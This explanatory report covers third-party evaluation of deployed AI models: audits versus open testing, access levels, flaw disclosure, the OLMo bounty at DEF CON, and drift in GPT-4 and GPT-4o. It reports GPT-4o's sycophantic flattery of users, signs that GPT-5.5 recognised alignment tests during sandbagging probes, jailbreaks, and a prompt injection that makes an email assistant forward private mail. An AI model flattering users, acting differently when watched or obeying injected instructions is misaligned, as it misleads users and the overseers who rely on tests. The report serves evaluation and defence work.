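# Continuous and one-off third-party evaluation of deployed AI models

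## What is tested, by whom and how often

Third-party evaluation is the testing or review of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, and outside evaluators check some of that work, add expertise the company lacks, or examine areas the company did not test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying or examine the company's own safety procedures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which describes practice among the large developers, treats third-party evaluation as a way to confirm or build confidence in a company's safety claims.

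Outsiders test deployed models in two main ways. A small team may examine a model for days or weeks and then write a report, or a large, changing group of people may keep testing it for as long as it is in use, sometimes for money.

### The parts of a deployed system

A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, picks a model by name, such as Opus 4.6. The name refers to a set of weights, the numbers that training produced, but in a product of this kind many other components also shape the answer. The system prompt is a text of standing instructions that the company places before the user's input. Tools let the model read files or run commands, and retrieved data are the documents and search results that the software adds to the conversation. Filters check inputs and outputs and block some of them. The harness, a layer of ordinary program code, determines how much of the earlier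 work the model gets back at each step and what happens after a failed action. Serving software distributes requests among machines and picks each successive word from the probabilities that the model computes.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five things evaluators should report about the tested system: the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its harness and its safeguards. The harness alone can change a result. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which test long, multi-step attacks, GPT-5.5 scored better when the harness condensed the task history while keeping the relevant context.

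A company can change most of these parts without changing the model's name. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes that Anthropic made in March and April 2026. On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug caused the software to clear it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from this instruction, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse on one of them.

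InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights and the API (the interface that other companies' programs use to call the model) stayed the same throughout. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would have measured a different system from the one Claude Code's users had.

Serving software can do the same thing by accident. In August 2025, Anthropic's servers began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to machines set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Users whose requests went to a wrong machine tended to be sent there again. On Google's cloud, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests to the same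 model, so two evaluators testing Sonnet 4 in the same hour could have had very different chances of encountering it.

These faults affected quality, and the account of them comes from Anthropic itself, which reported no weakening of safeguards in either year. But safety filters and safety-related lines of the system prompt sit in the same layers, and a company can change them in the same ways.

### Frequency, number of testers and access

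A one-off audit is a time-limited evaluation by a defined team, and its findings describe the system as it was on those dates. A periodic audit repeats the evaluation on a schedule or after an important change. Continuous testing recurs or stays open while the system is in use. In open testing, many people test the system using approaches they choose themselves, in a competition, a bounty programme or ordinary use. A bounty programme offers to pay outsiders for flaws that meet published criteria, either on a standing basis or for a limited time. A flaw is any behaviour of an AI system that breaks its stated policy or causes harm, whether or not it results from a software defect.

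*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "audit" for work that relies on deep access to non-public information and covers the company's practices as well as its models. By that standard, questioning a model through an API for a week is an evaluation, not an audit. In everyday usage, people call both audits.

These definitions combine three choices: how often testing happens, how many people do it, and how much access the company gives them. Actual arrangements mix these choices more freely than the usual contrast between an audit, done once by a few people with deep access, and a bounty, open all the time to many people with public accounts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several kinds of work by outside parties, two of which appear below.

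| Arrangement | How often | Who tests | Access | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model | Once, for four business days | One specialist non-profit | The model before public release | NPR |
| Expert probing of GPT-5 on biology | Once, before launch | A panel of subject experts | A version that does not refuse | OpenAI |
| Review of OpenAI's worst-case tests on gpt-oss | Once, over several weeks | Invited assessors | The company's methods and results | OpenAI |
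| Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic | Standing | One firm's team | Similar to an employee's | NPR |
| Complaints about Claude Code | All the time | Any user | The ordinary product | Anthropic |
| A bounty open for one week | Once, for seven days | Anyone who qualifies | Whatever the rules grant | Hypothetical |

A one-week bounty may draw hundreds of testers, but its results go out of date just as those of a one-week audit do. Accenture's team is small but remains in place. For gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained the model towards misuse to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it after release. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the computing power to repeat that. The outside assessors ran no large experiments of their own but reviewed the methods and evidence, and their recommendations changed the final procedure.

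Tests need to be repeated for two reasons. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by the AI policy group Fathom, argues that a single test run cannot establish that a system is sound, because the same input can produce different outputs by chance. Running the test fifty times in one afternoon addresses that problem. But the system prompt may change the following month, so evaluators also have to return and test again.

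Repeating an evaluation is useful only if the new result can be compared with the earlier one. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to keep the scoring fixed in every case but lets them vary the prompts to find the most each model can do. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, followed a similar rule. When it enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and evaluated the models again, which OpenAI notes with approval.

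Automated tests are easy to repeat often, but automation skews testing towards what a machine can score. NAAIMES suggests using automated tests as a baseline or screen, alongside periodic human review. Brundage and colleagues match the type of review to how quickly things change. They propose continuous automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration, a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident, and periodic in-depth study of slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture.

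### Levels of access

With the lowest level of access, an evaluator tests the model through a public account after its release. This shows how the system behaves for its users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least the ability to query the trained model, because querying yields concrete evidence about that particular system. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards on a public account can hide the model's capabilities, and that request limits may keep the sample too small for statistical analysis.

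The next step is to test the model with its safeguards off. The developer can disable the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Testers can then tell whether a model lacks a capability or is refusing to use it, which can look the same from outside. OpenAI gave models with and without safety measures to organisations that test for cyber and biological risks.

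A developer may also show evaluators the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by telling it, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove the capability or block deployment. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model thought its alignment was being tested, against 0% in the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed these signs and been more reassured than the evidence justified.

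Deeper access includes the model's internal numbers, such as log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, or word fragment. An evaluator who has them can compute the chance of a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Without them, the evaluator has to estimate that chance by repeating the question many times and counting how often the answer appears. Some evaluators may also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data to bring out behaviour that earlier safety training suppressed. Full access to the weights lets them trace and alter the signals inside the network. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods exposed capabilities that questioning the model had missed entirely. A developer can grant much of this access through an interface, without the weights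 leaving its servers.

Access to a company's internal records is separate from access to the model. These records include the system prompt, the make-up of the training data, the company's own test results and the transcripts of its adversarial tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) introduces the term "outside-the-box" access for this. An evaluator can have extensive access to the model and little to the records, or the reverse. OpenAI, for example, once made a very limited disclosure to METR by assuring it that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

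The common labels of black-box, grey-box and white-box access hide some of these differences. Charnock and colleagues count access as black-box even when the model's safeguards are off and the evaluator can see its reasoning, because the evaluator is still only exchanging text with the model. For them, grey-box access begins with partial internals such as log-probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means access to the logs, the prompts in force, the retrieval stores and the record of tool calls, but not the weights or the training data. A bank that runs its own assistant on another company's model would have grey-box access in this forensic sense, but might have only black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' sense. Listing what the evaluator could see and do is safer than using any of the three labels.

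The time available limits what evaluators can do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, a team can run existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but it can seldom design new tests or repeat the ones that failed for technical reasons. A longer evaluation period before release causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during that time, so the evaluators may end up reporting on a version that is never released.

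Giving evaluators deeper access also creates risks. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a leaked record of successful attacks would help attackers. Companies respond by attaching conditions to access. OpenAI, for example, requires its assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish from the work.

### Where the two models come from

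The one-off audit resembles the financial audit and the penetration test, in which a client hires a team, gives it access to its books or network under contract, and receives a report. Brundage and colleagues cite both to show that companies can share sensitive material with outsiders on controlled terms. Open testing comes from software security. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) recounts that for about thirty years, outside researchers have reported software vulnerabilities (defects in code or configuration that an attacker can exploit) to the vendor first and kept them from the public until the vendor has had time to act. *FLARE-AI* (2026) credits the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University with much of the groundwork for this practice. Vendors came to accept it because their own staff could not find every vulnerability, and bug bounties added payment for reports.

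Neither the financial audit nor the bug report fits a deployed model exactly. A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, while an assistant can change soon after it is evaluated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A bug report is meant for a defect that someone can locate and patch.

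The evidence on each design therefore has to show which flaws it finds, how soon it finds them, and how long the findings hold. The Claude Code episode gives a rough first indication for one case. Users with no special access noticed a problem that Anthropic's own tests could not reproduce at the time, but the users could not tell what had changed. Anthropic's engineers had full access and still needed more than a week to trace the bug in the handling of old reasoning. The three changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Even with deep access to the live system, a team that audited the product in February and again in May would have missed all three.

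## How flaws in AI models differ from software vulnerabilities

Bug reports work because software vendors and researchers follow an agreed sequence of steps, each of which normally has a clear outcome. A flaw in an AI model can go through the same steps, but people can reasonably disagree about the outcome of most of them.

### The path of a software vulnerability

Suppose a researcher finds that an online shop's search box passes typed text to the database as a command, so any visitor can read other customers' orders. She sends the vendor the version number and the exact input. An engineer installs that version, types that input and sees the orders, and this one success is enough to establish that the vulnerability exists.

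The case then receives labels that the whole industry understands. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* lists several of these. An entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which the non-profit MITRE manages, identifies the case, while companion schemes name the affected product and the type of mistake behind it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) adds a severity score from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data the attack exposes. CVE Program guidance calls for an identifier for any public disclosure that meets its criteria, whatever the severity.

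When a researcher reports a software vulnerability, the vendor fixes the faulty code and releases a numbered update. Anyone can check the fix by entering the input that triggered the flaw into the new version. The researcher publishes her findings once the update is out, or after an agreed period, often 90 days. Customers then compare their version number with the record to see whether they need to act.

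### Where a model flaw leaves that path

A tester might ask a deployed assistant how much of a common painkiller a small child can take in a day, and be told an amount that could damage the child's liver. She sends the question to the vendor, where an engineer pastes it into the same product and gets a correct, cautious answer.

The tester and the engineer may both be right, since identical requests can produce different answers. The tester therefore repeats the request 200 times and gets three dangerous answers, a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, an engineer who tries once has a 98.5% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and one who tries ten times still has an 86% chance. The vendor may also have changed the product. Users of an online service seldom see a version number, and after a change nobody outside the company can test the old version.

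A reproducible wrong answer may still not count as a flaw, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* compares the problem to reporting errors in a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to a small update of the training data, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Other outputs are so harmful that a developer cannot accept them even once. A dangerous dose in 1.5% of answers falls between these extremes, and whether it counts as a flaw depends on how much harm is judged acceptable.

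The judgement also depends on what the vendor promised. The same answer goes against the stated purpose of a product sold for health questions, but perhaps not that of a raw model released for other companies to build on. Microsoft (2023) made a similar distinction for prompt injection, in which an outsider inserts instructions into the text a model reads. It classifies prompt injection as a vulnerability when the inserted instructions make the model deviate from its intended behaviour, not merely because part of a prompt can be injected.

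Software severity scores also fit AI flaws poorly. CVSS has no entry for how often an attack succeeds when the outcome varies by chance, and *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) notes that version 3.1, still in wide use, misses some problems specific to language models, such as an input that keeps a model reasoning until it exhausts its computing resources. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a shared severity scale on the grounds that jailbreaks will never go away completely and companies need to know which to handle first. For the painkiller answer, a scale would have to combine the harm of one wrong dose with how often the model gives one and how many people ask. At 10,000 such questions a day, a 1.5% rate would mean 150 dangerous answers daily.

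Repairing a model is harder still, because there is usually no faulty line of code to fix. The vendor can add a filter, change the system prompt, retrain the model or tell users not to rely on it for medicine. A filter that recognises the tester's wording may miss a parent who asks in another language or gives the child's weight instead of the age. A broader filter may block a parent who needs to know whether a normal dose is safe. Retraining alters weights the model also uses for other tasks, so it can change behaviour unrelated to medicine. Even a small edit to the system prompt can have side effects. Anthropic found that a limit on reply length lowered its coding assistant's scores on a test.

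Disclosure is the last step, and the tester may not know where to send her report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors offered no disclosure channel. Coverage was 90% for traditional security flaws, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up. Under its policy, OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers to security vulnerabilities in its own products but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses, which it wants people to report through other channels. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, described his own practice for disclosing AI flaws as little more than writing a paper and posting it online. According to Freedom to Tinker, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he gave an example of why the rules are unclear: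 a flaw in a model that other companies use through an API affects each of those companies as well as the developer.

Publishing a flaw also protects users less in AI models than in software, because users may have no update to install and no version number they can check to see whether they are safe.

### A report on three dangerous answers

The tester can still write a report that the vendor can use. It has to let someone else repeat the measurement, and it has to explain why the result matters. *FLARE-AI*, whose researchers consulted 49 experts in 32 organisations, found that developers need the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, which determines the applicable law. Most of the 12 reporting systems in its survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free text box. For the painkiller case, a full report might look like this:

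| Item | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| System | Model and version, product, website or API, country, date and time |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), tools, memory, any known system prompt |
| Prompts | The exact text of 20 phrasings, each asked in ten new conversations |
| Result | 3 dangerous answers in 200 trials, with all 200 transcripts |
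| Interval | 0.3% to 4.3%, at 95% confidence |
| Scoring | A written rule for "dangerous", applied separately by two pharmacists |
| Policy | The sentence in the vendor's policy or product description that the answers contradict |
| Possible harm | The dose given, the safe maximum and who would be likely to follow the advice |

The interval matters because three failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Another 200 trials of the same system could easily produce one failure or six, so a vendor that sees one should not conclude that the problem has shrunk. The tester attaches the 197 acceptable answers so that the vendor can tell she ran 200 trials, rather than running 20,000 and reporting only the worst results.

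The interval is also valid only if the trials are independent and share one failure rate, which may not be true. If all three failures came from a single phrasing, the model failed on 3 of 10 attempts with that wording and on none of the other 190. The vendor would then look for a cause in the wording, and the overall rate of 1.5% would reflect the tester's mix of questions more than what parents experience.

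Suppose the vendor adds a filter, repeats the 200 trials and finds no dangerous answers. This is weak evidence that the filter works. If the filter had no effect and the three failures fell at random among the 400 trials, all three would land in the first 200 about one time in eight. A thousand trials without a dangerous answer would be much more convincing. Even if the true failure rate were 0.3%, the low end of the interval, that result would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

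A good test of the repair would run the old and new versions side by side with the same settings, so that other changes to the product do not distort the comparison. It would include phrasings that the engineers had not seen when they built the filter, written like real messages from parents, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It would also include ordinary questions that the assistant should answer, to catch excessive refusals, and a broad set of unrelated tasks. The vendor should keep the original prompts and rerun them with each release, because a later version can reintroduce the flaw.

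### A procedure for disclosing flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, proposes a standard procedure for this sort of report. It builds on the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its uses. The paper proposes that the card cover the whole system, including filters, and state the system's intent and scope. Intent is the system's purpose, with measurable targets where possible, such as a false positive rate of 0.001 for a malware detector. Scope sets the boundaries and lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope. This definition is narrower than one that counts every harmful behaviour, but it gives both sides a written standard to refer to in a dispute.

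The reporter submits a set of inputs and outputs and explains which part of the card they contradict. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It may ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because the reporter picked unrepresentative samples. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data the vendor won't show the reporter and can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection. Software security has similar ways to appeal, but Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee think the need is greater here because the vendor is often the only party with enough data to verify a claim. Once the vendor or panel accepts a flaw, the system stores the samples and retests them periodically.

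One weakness is that the vendor writes the card, and could describe its model so vaguely, or exclude so much, that almost nothing would count as a flaw. To limit this, the proposal includes a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once a set share of users rely on the model for it, whether or not the vendor intended that use. If a large share of a chatbot's users asked about medicines, its maker could not dismiss the painkiller report by saying the chatbot was meant for entertainment. But the proposal does not set the threshold, and the vendor would usually hold the usage data needed to apply it.

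### The OLMo bounty at DEF CON

The proposal had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate model, WildGuard, screened harmful prompts and answers. The organisers deliberately wrote a model card with claims too ambitious for any model to meet, and offered $10,000 in bounties for evidence against the card.

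Participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400. Staff from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether the problem in each report was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

The panel didn't have time to judge every report in full, so it checked the simplest requirements first and sent most submissions back at that stage. The most common problem was that a report contained only a single prompt that made the model misbehave in an already known way. One working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability in a software bounty, but these judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. To keep participants engaged, they introduced a $50 award for interesting single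 prompts alongside the $500 award for systematic failures. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying the $50 award for them. One security engineer was annoyed by the change at first, but learned to build broader demonstrations and earned $2,350.

A configuration mistake affected many of the results. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the event's software sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo could fail to follow those instructions. The panel discovered this more permissive setting only while processing reports, and participants could not see it. Many of the successful jailbreaks are therefore better evidence about how the organisers connected the two models than about either model alone.

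The panel also struggled to decide what counted as harm. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, or on the laws and customs of the user's country. Some reports needed legal or chemical expertise. The tools did not let participants mark outputs as safe or unsafe, and the available automatic scoring confused people more than it helped. In several submissions, the reporter's argument did not match the logged data.

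The clearest repair concerned legal advice. A participant with a policy research background noticed that the model card's broad claims seemed to cover it, and showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes invented the details. The panel changed the card to rule out this use. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make harm among responsible users much less likely, and they point to earlier cases in which lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that chatbots had made up. But the model's weights did not change, so the new text helps only people who read it, and the event did not measure how many would.

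The trial shows that people with little experience of AI testing can learn to produce statistical evidence within two days, at least with experts there to help. It is weaker evidence about independent appeals, because although volunteers helped participants argue their case, the judges came mainly from the developer and its safety partner, and the account describes no outside panel with the power to overrule them.

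The organisers had put the event together in three months from four separate pieces of software, and they concluded that a proper report template would have saved much of the work. *FLARE-AI* offers a form with six required fields and up to about 30 in all. Early questions cover whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. The form then produces a machine-readable file and, if the reporter wishes, sends it to several developers and incident databases at once, which saves effort when one attack works on several companies' models. Security researchers have tried early versions on real flaws, but nobody has yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

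### What carries over from software security

At the 2024 workshop where Carlini spoke, Casey Ellis argued that discovering AI vulnerabilities is very similar to discovering software ones. Ellis founded Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for companies and supplied part of the software for the OLMo event. According to Freedom to Tinker, he also said that every system has vulnerabilities and that vendors can only prepare for them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, saw useful lessons in software security, particularly its legal protections for researchers, but stressed the differences. She said that because AI systems are probabilistic, it is hard to identify the harm they cause and the mechanism behind it, and therefore hard to reduce the harm.

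Ellis and Chowdhury disagree less than it seems, because Ellis was talking about finding flaws and Chowdhury mainly about what happens after they are found. The OLMo event supports both views. Hackers quickly found ways around the filter using habits they had learned on ordinary software, but most of the trouble came when they and the panel had to decide what those findings meant.

Many flaws in AI products also go through the software vulnerability process without difficulty. At the workshop, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's CERT said that ordinary secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Such flaws can be in the libraries that run a model, the database that stores conversations or the code that connects a model to its tools. One example is a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. The record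 published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected versions, and customers on the 17.8 series could fix the problem by upgrading to 17.8.2. The person who reported the flaw found it through GitLab's bug bounty programme.

NVIDIA argues that CVE entries should track discrete, fixable weaknesses. It would therefore apply them to the frameworks, APIs and applications around a model, because it considers susceptibility to known kinds of attack a property of machine learning in general. NVIDIA releases models and has an interest in keeping them off the CVE list, but its distinction is still useful. A similar one appears in the software industry's catalogue of weaknesses, which now has an entry for software that fails to neutralise untrusted text before putting it into a prompt. According to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, however, a jailbreak may have a different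 root cause.

In practice, a flaw can be treated as a software vulnerability if changing one identifiable component makes the attack fail every time. Consider an email assistant that reads a malicious message and forwards private correspondence to a stranger. The model follows instructions in such messages some fraction of the time, and retraining may only lower that fraction. The assistant's permission to send mail without asking the user is a setting that the vendor can quickly remove. The reporter should describe both problems, since the vendor can fix the permission while it is still measuring the model's behaviour. If a server shows one customer's conversations to another, that flaw belongs entirely in the software vulnerability process.

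Leaks of private data from a model itself resemble software vulnerabilities in some ways but not others. Researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data gave OpenAI the usual 90 days' notice before publishing. This worked well enough, even though the memorised text was in the model's weights rather than in a line of code.

### The argument about fixed guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that a vendor cannot eliminate any phrasings that still get past filtering and retraining by blocking them one by one until none remain. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a peer-reviewed journal published the article in May 2026. The argument extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

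In Vassilev's model, a company's policy forbids certain prompts. Its guardrails act as a checker, a program that receives a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev first assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.

The main theorem states that for every checker there is some truth T that it cannot confirm with any proof. The proof follows a method that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

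1. Let T be the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so T is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms T for some x, and then outputs that x.
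4. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n, it is far shorter than n bits.
5. If it ever stopped, a short program would have output a prompt that only long programs can output. So it never stops, and the checker never confirms T.

Another theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a company could in principle check every one, but Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to do it. The proof has two cases. If short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, T is false for all of them, and the theorem holds only trivially, because the checker does not confirm a false statement. Otherwise, the earlier argument applies.

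Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST announced the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. The theorems do not establish this on their own. The true statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without computing that length. The same theorem applies to a filter that rejects every prompt, yet no attack gets past that filter. The search in step 3 also works only if a program can list the forbidden prompts, which is the job a guardrail has to do. To support Vassilev's conclusion, the proof would have to connect the unprovable statement to a prompt that a useful system wrongly accepts.

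The conclusion may well still be true. Vassilev's better argument for it is that language is ambiguous. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief, and it may be impossible to tell which from the words alone. Attackers can keep inventing new ways to disguise a request, while a filter that blocks everything doubtful will also block the historian and the student.

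Based on this work, NIST recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails whenever one is found, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Neither theorem contains an estimate of the resources required or of how much each update adds to them, so a vendor can find out only by testing.

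## How test results change over time

An evaluator who repeats a test after three months will often get a different result, for three main reasons. The provider may have changed the system. The world around the system may have changed, for example because people now ask it about other things or the web pages it searches contain more falsehoods. Or the system may be the same, but the testers have become better at bringing out what it can do.

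Whether the first result was right, and whether it still applies, depends on why the later result differs. If the provider changed the system, the first result was right at the time but no longer applies. If the world changed, the system may still answer the old questions the same way, but those questions no longer represent how people use it. If the testers improved, the first result understated the system's abilities or flaws from the start. Chance and corrections to the scoring can be mistaken for any of these causes.

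### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known claim that a deployed model had become worse concerns GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered through its API, one from March and one from June. Because the method was also the same, any large difference had to come from OpenAI's changes to the model.

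In one test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 prime and 500 composite numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The researchers attribute GPT-4's fall partly to a change in how it followed instructions. The March version wrote out its steps, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but the June version skipped them and wrote about four characters, little more than "No". Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so asking for steps raised accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March but only 0.1 in June.

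The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about nearly every composite number but only 2.4% of the primes. The first version of the paper tested only primes. On that test, a model that couldn't tell primes from composites would score near 100% if it nearly always answered "prime" and near zero if it nearly always answered "composite".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and ran the missing half of the test on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task, and OpenAI's update had only changed the model's usual guess.

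The 84% in the later version of the paper seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on a balanced test. The discrepancy probably arises because the two tests used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so the model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only these three divisors and called everything else prime would score about 91% on their balanced test. A score of 84% is therefore good evidence that the March version could recognise easy composite numbers, but not that it could work out whether a hard number was prime.

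When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed the primes up to 139 as possible divisors and stated that none of them divided the number, but it showed no division. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor say the model only pretended to check.

They argue more broadly that a change in a model's behaviour does not mean it has lost a capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and which the developer does not repeat for the same model. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. The coding test had a similar problem, because the researchers checked only whether the whole output would run. The June version added explanatory text around its programs, so a correct program could count as a failure. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American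 in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about capability, but users of a deployed product are affected by its behaviour. As they say, a developer whose software stops working after an update gains little from knowing that another prompt would still work. The same update made GPT-4 less willing to answer sensitive questions, which mattered to anyone checking its safeguards, whether or not the model still had the knowledge to answer. For an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, however, a fall in the score is not reassuring, since a different prompt may restore it.

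### What the companies reported in 2025

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions because OpenAI kept both available. Companies rarely keep old versions of apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok available, so much of what outsiders know about changes to them comes from statements the companies issued after something went wrong.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company had already made several major updates under that name in less than a year. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together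 weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard test sets showed no problem with the update, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and related problems, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to rely on the test and trial results. The user trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the model's answers were too focused on pleasing them.

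Usage data and complaints over the following weekend convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and started to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test set that matched how people used ChatGPT in 2024 would have missed some of the conversations in which flattery did the most harm in 2025.

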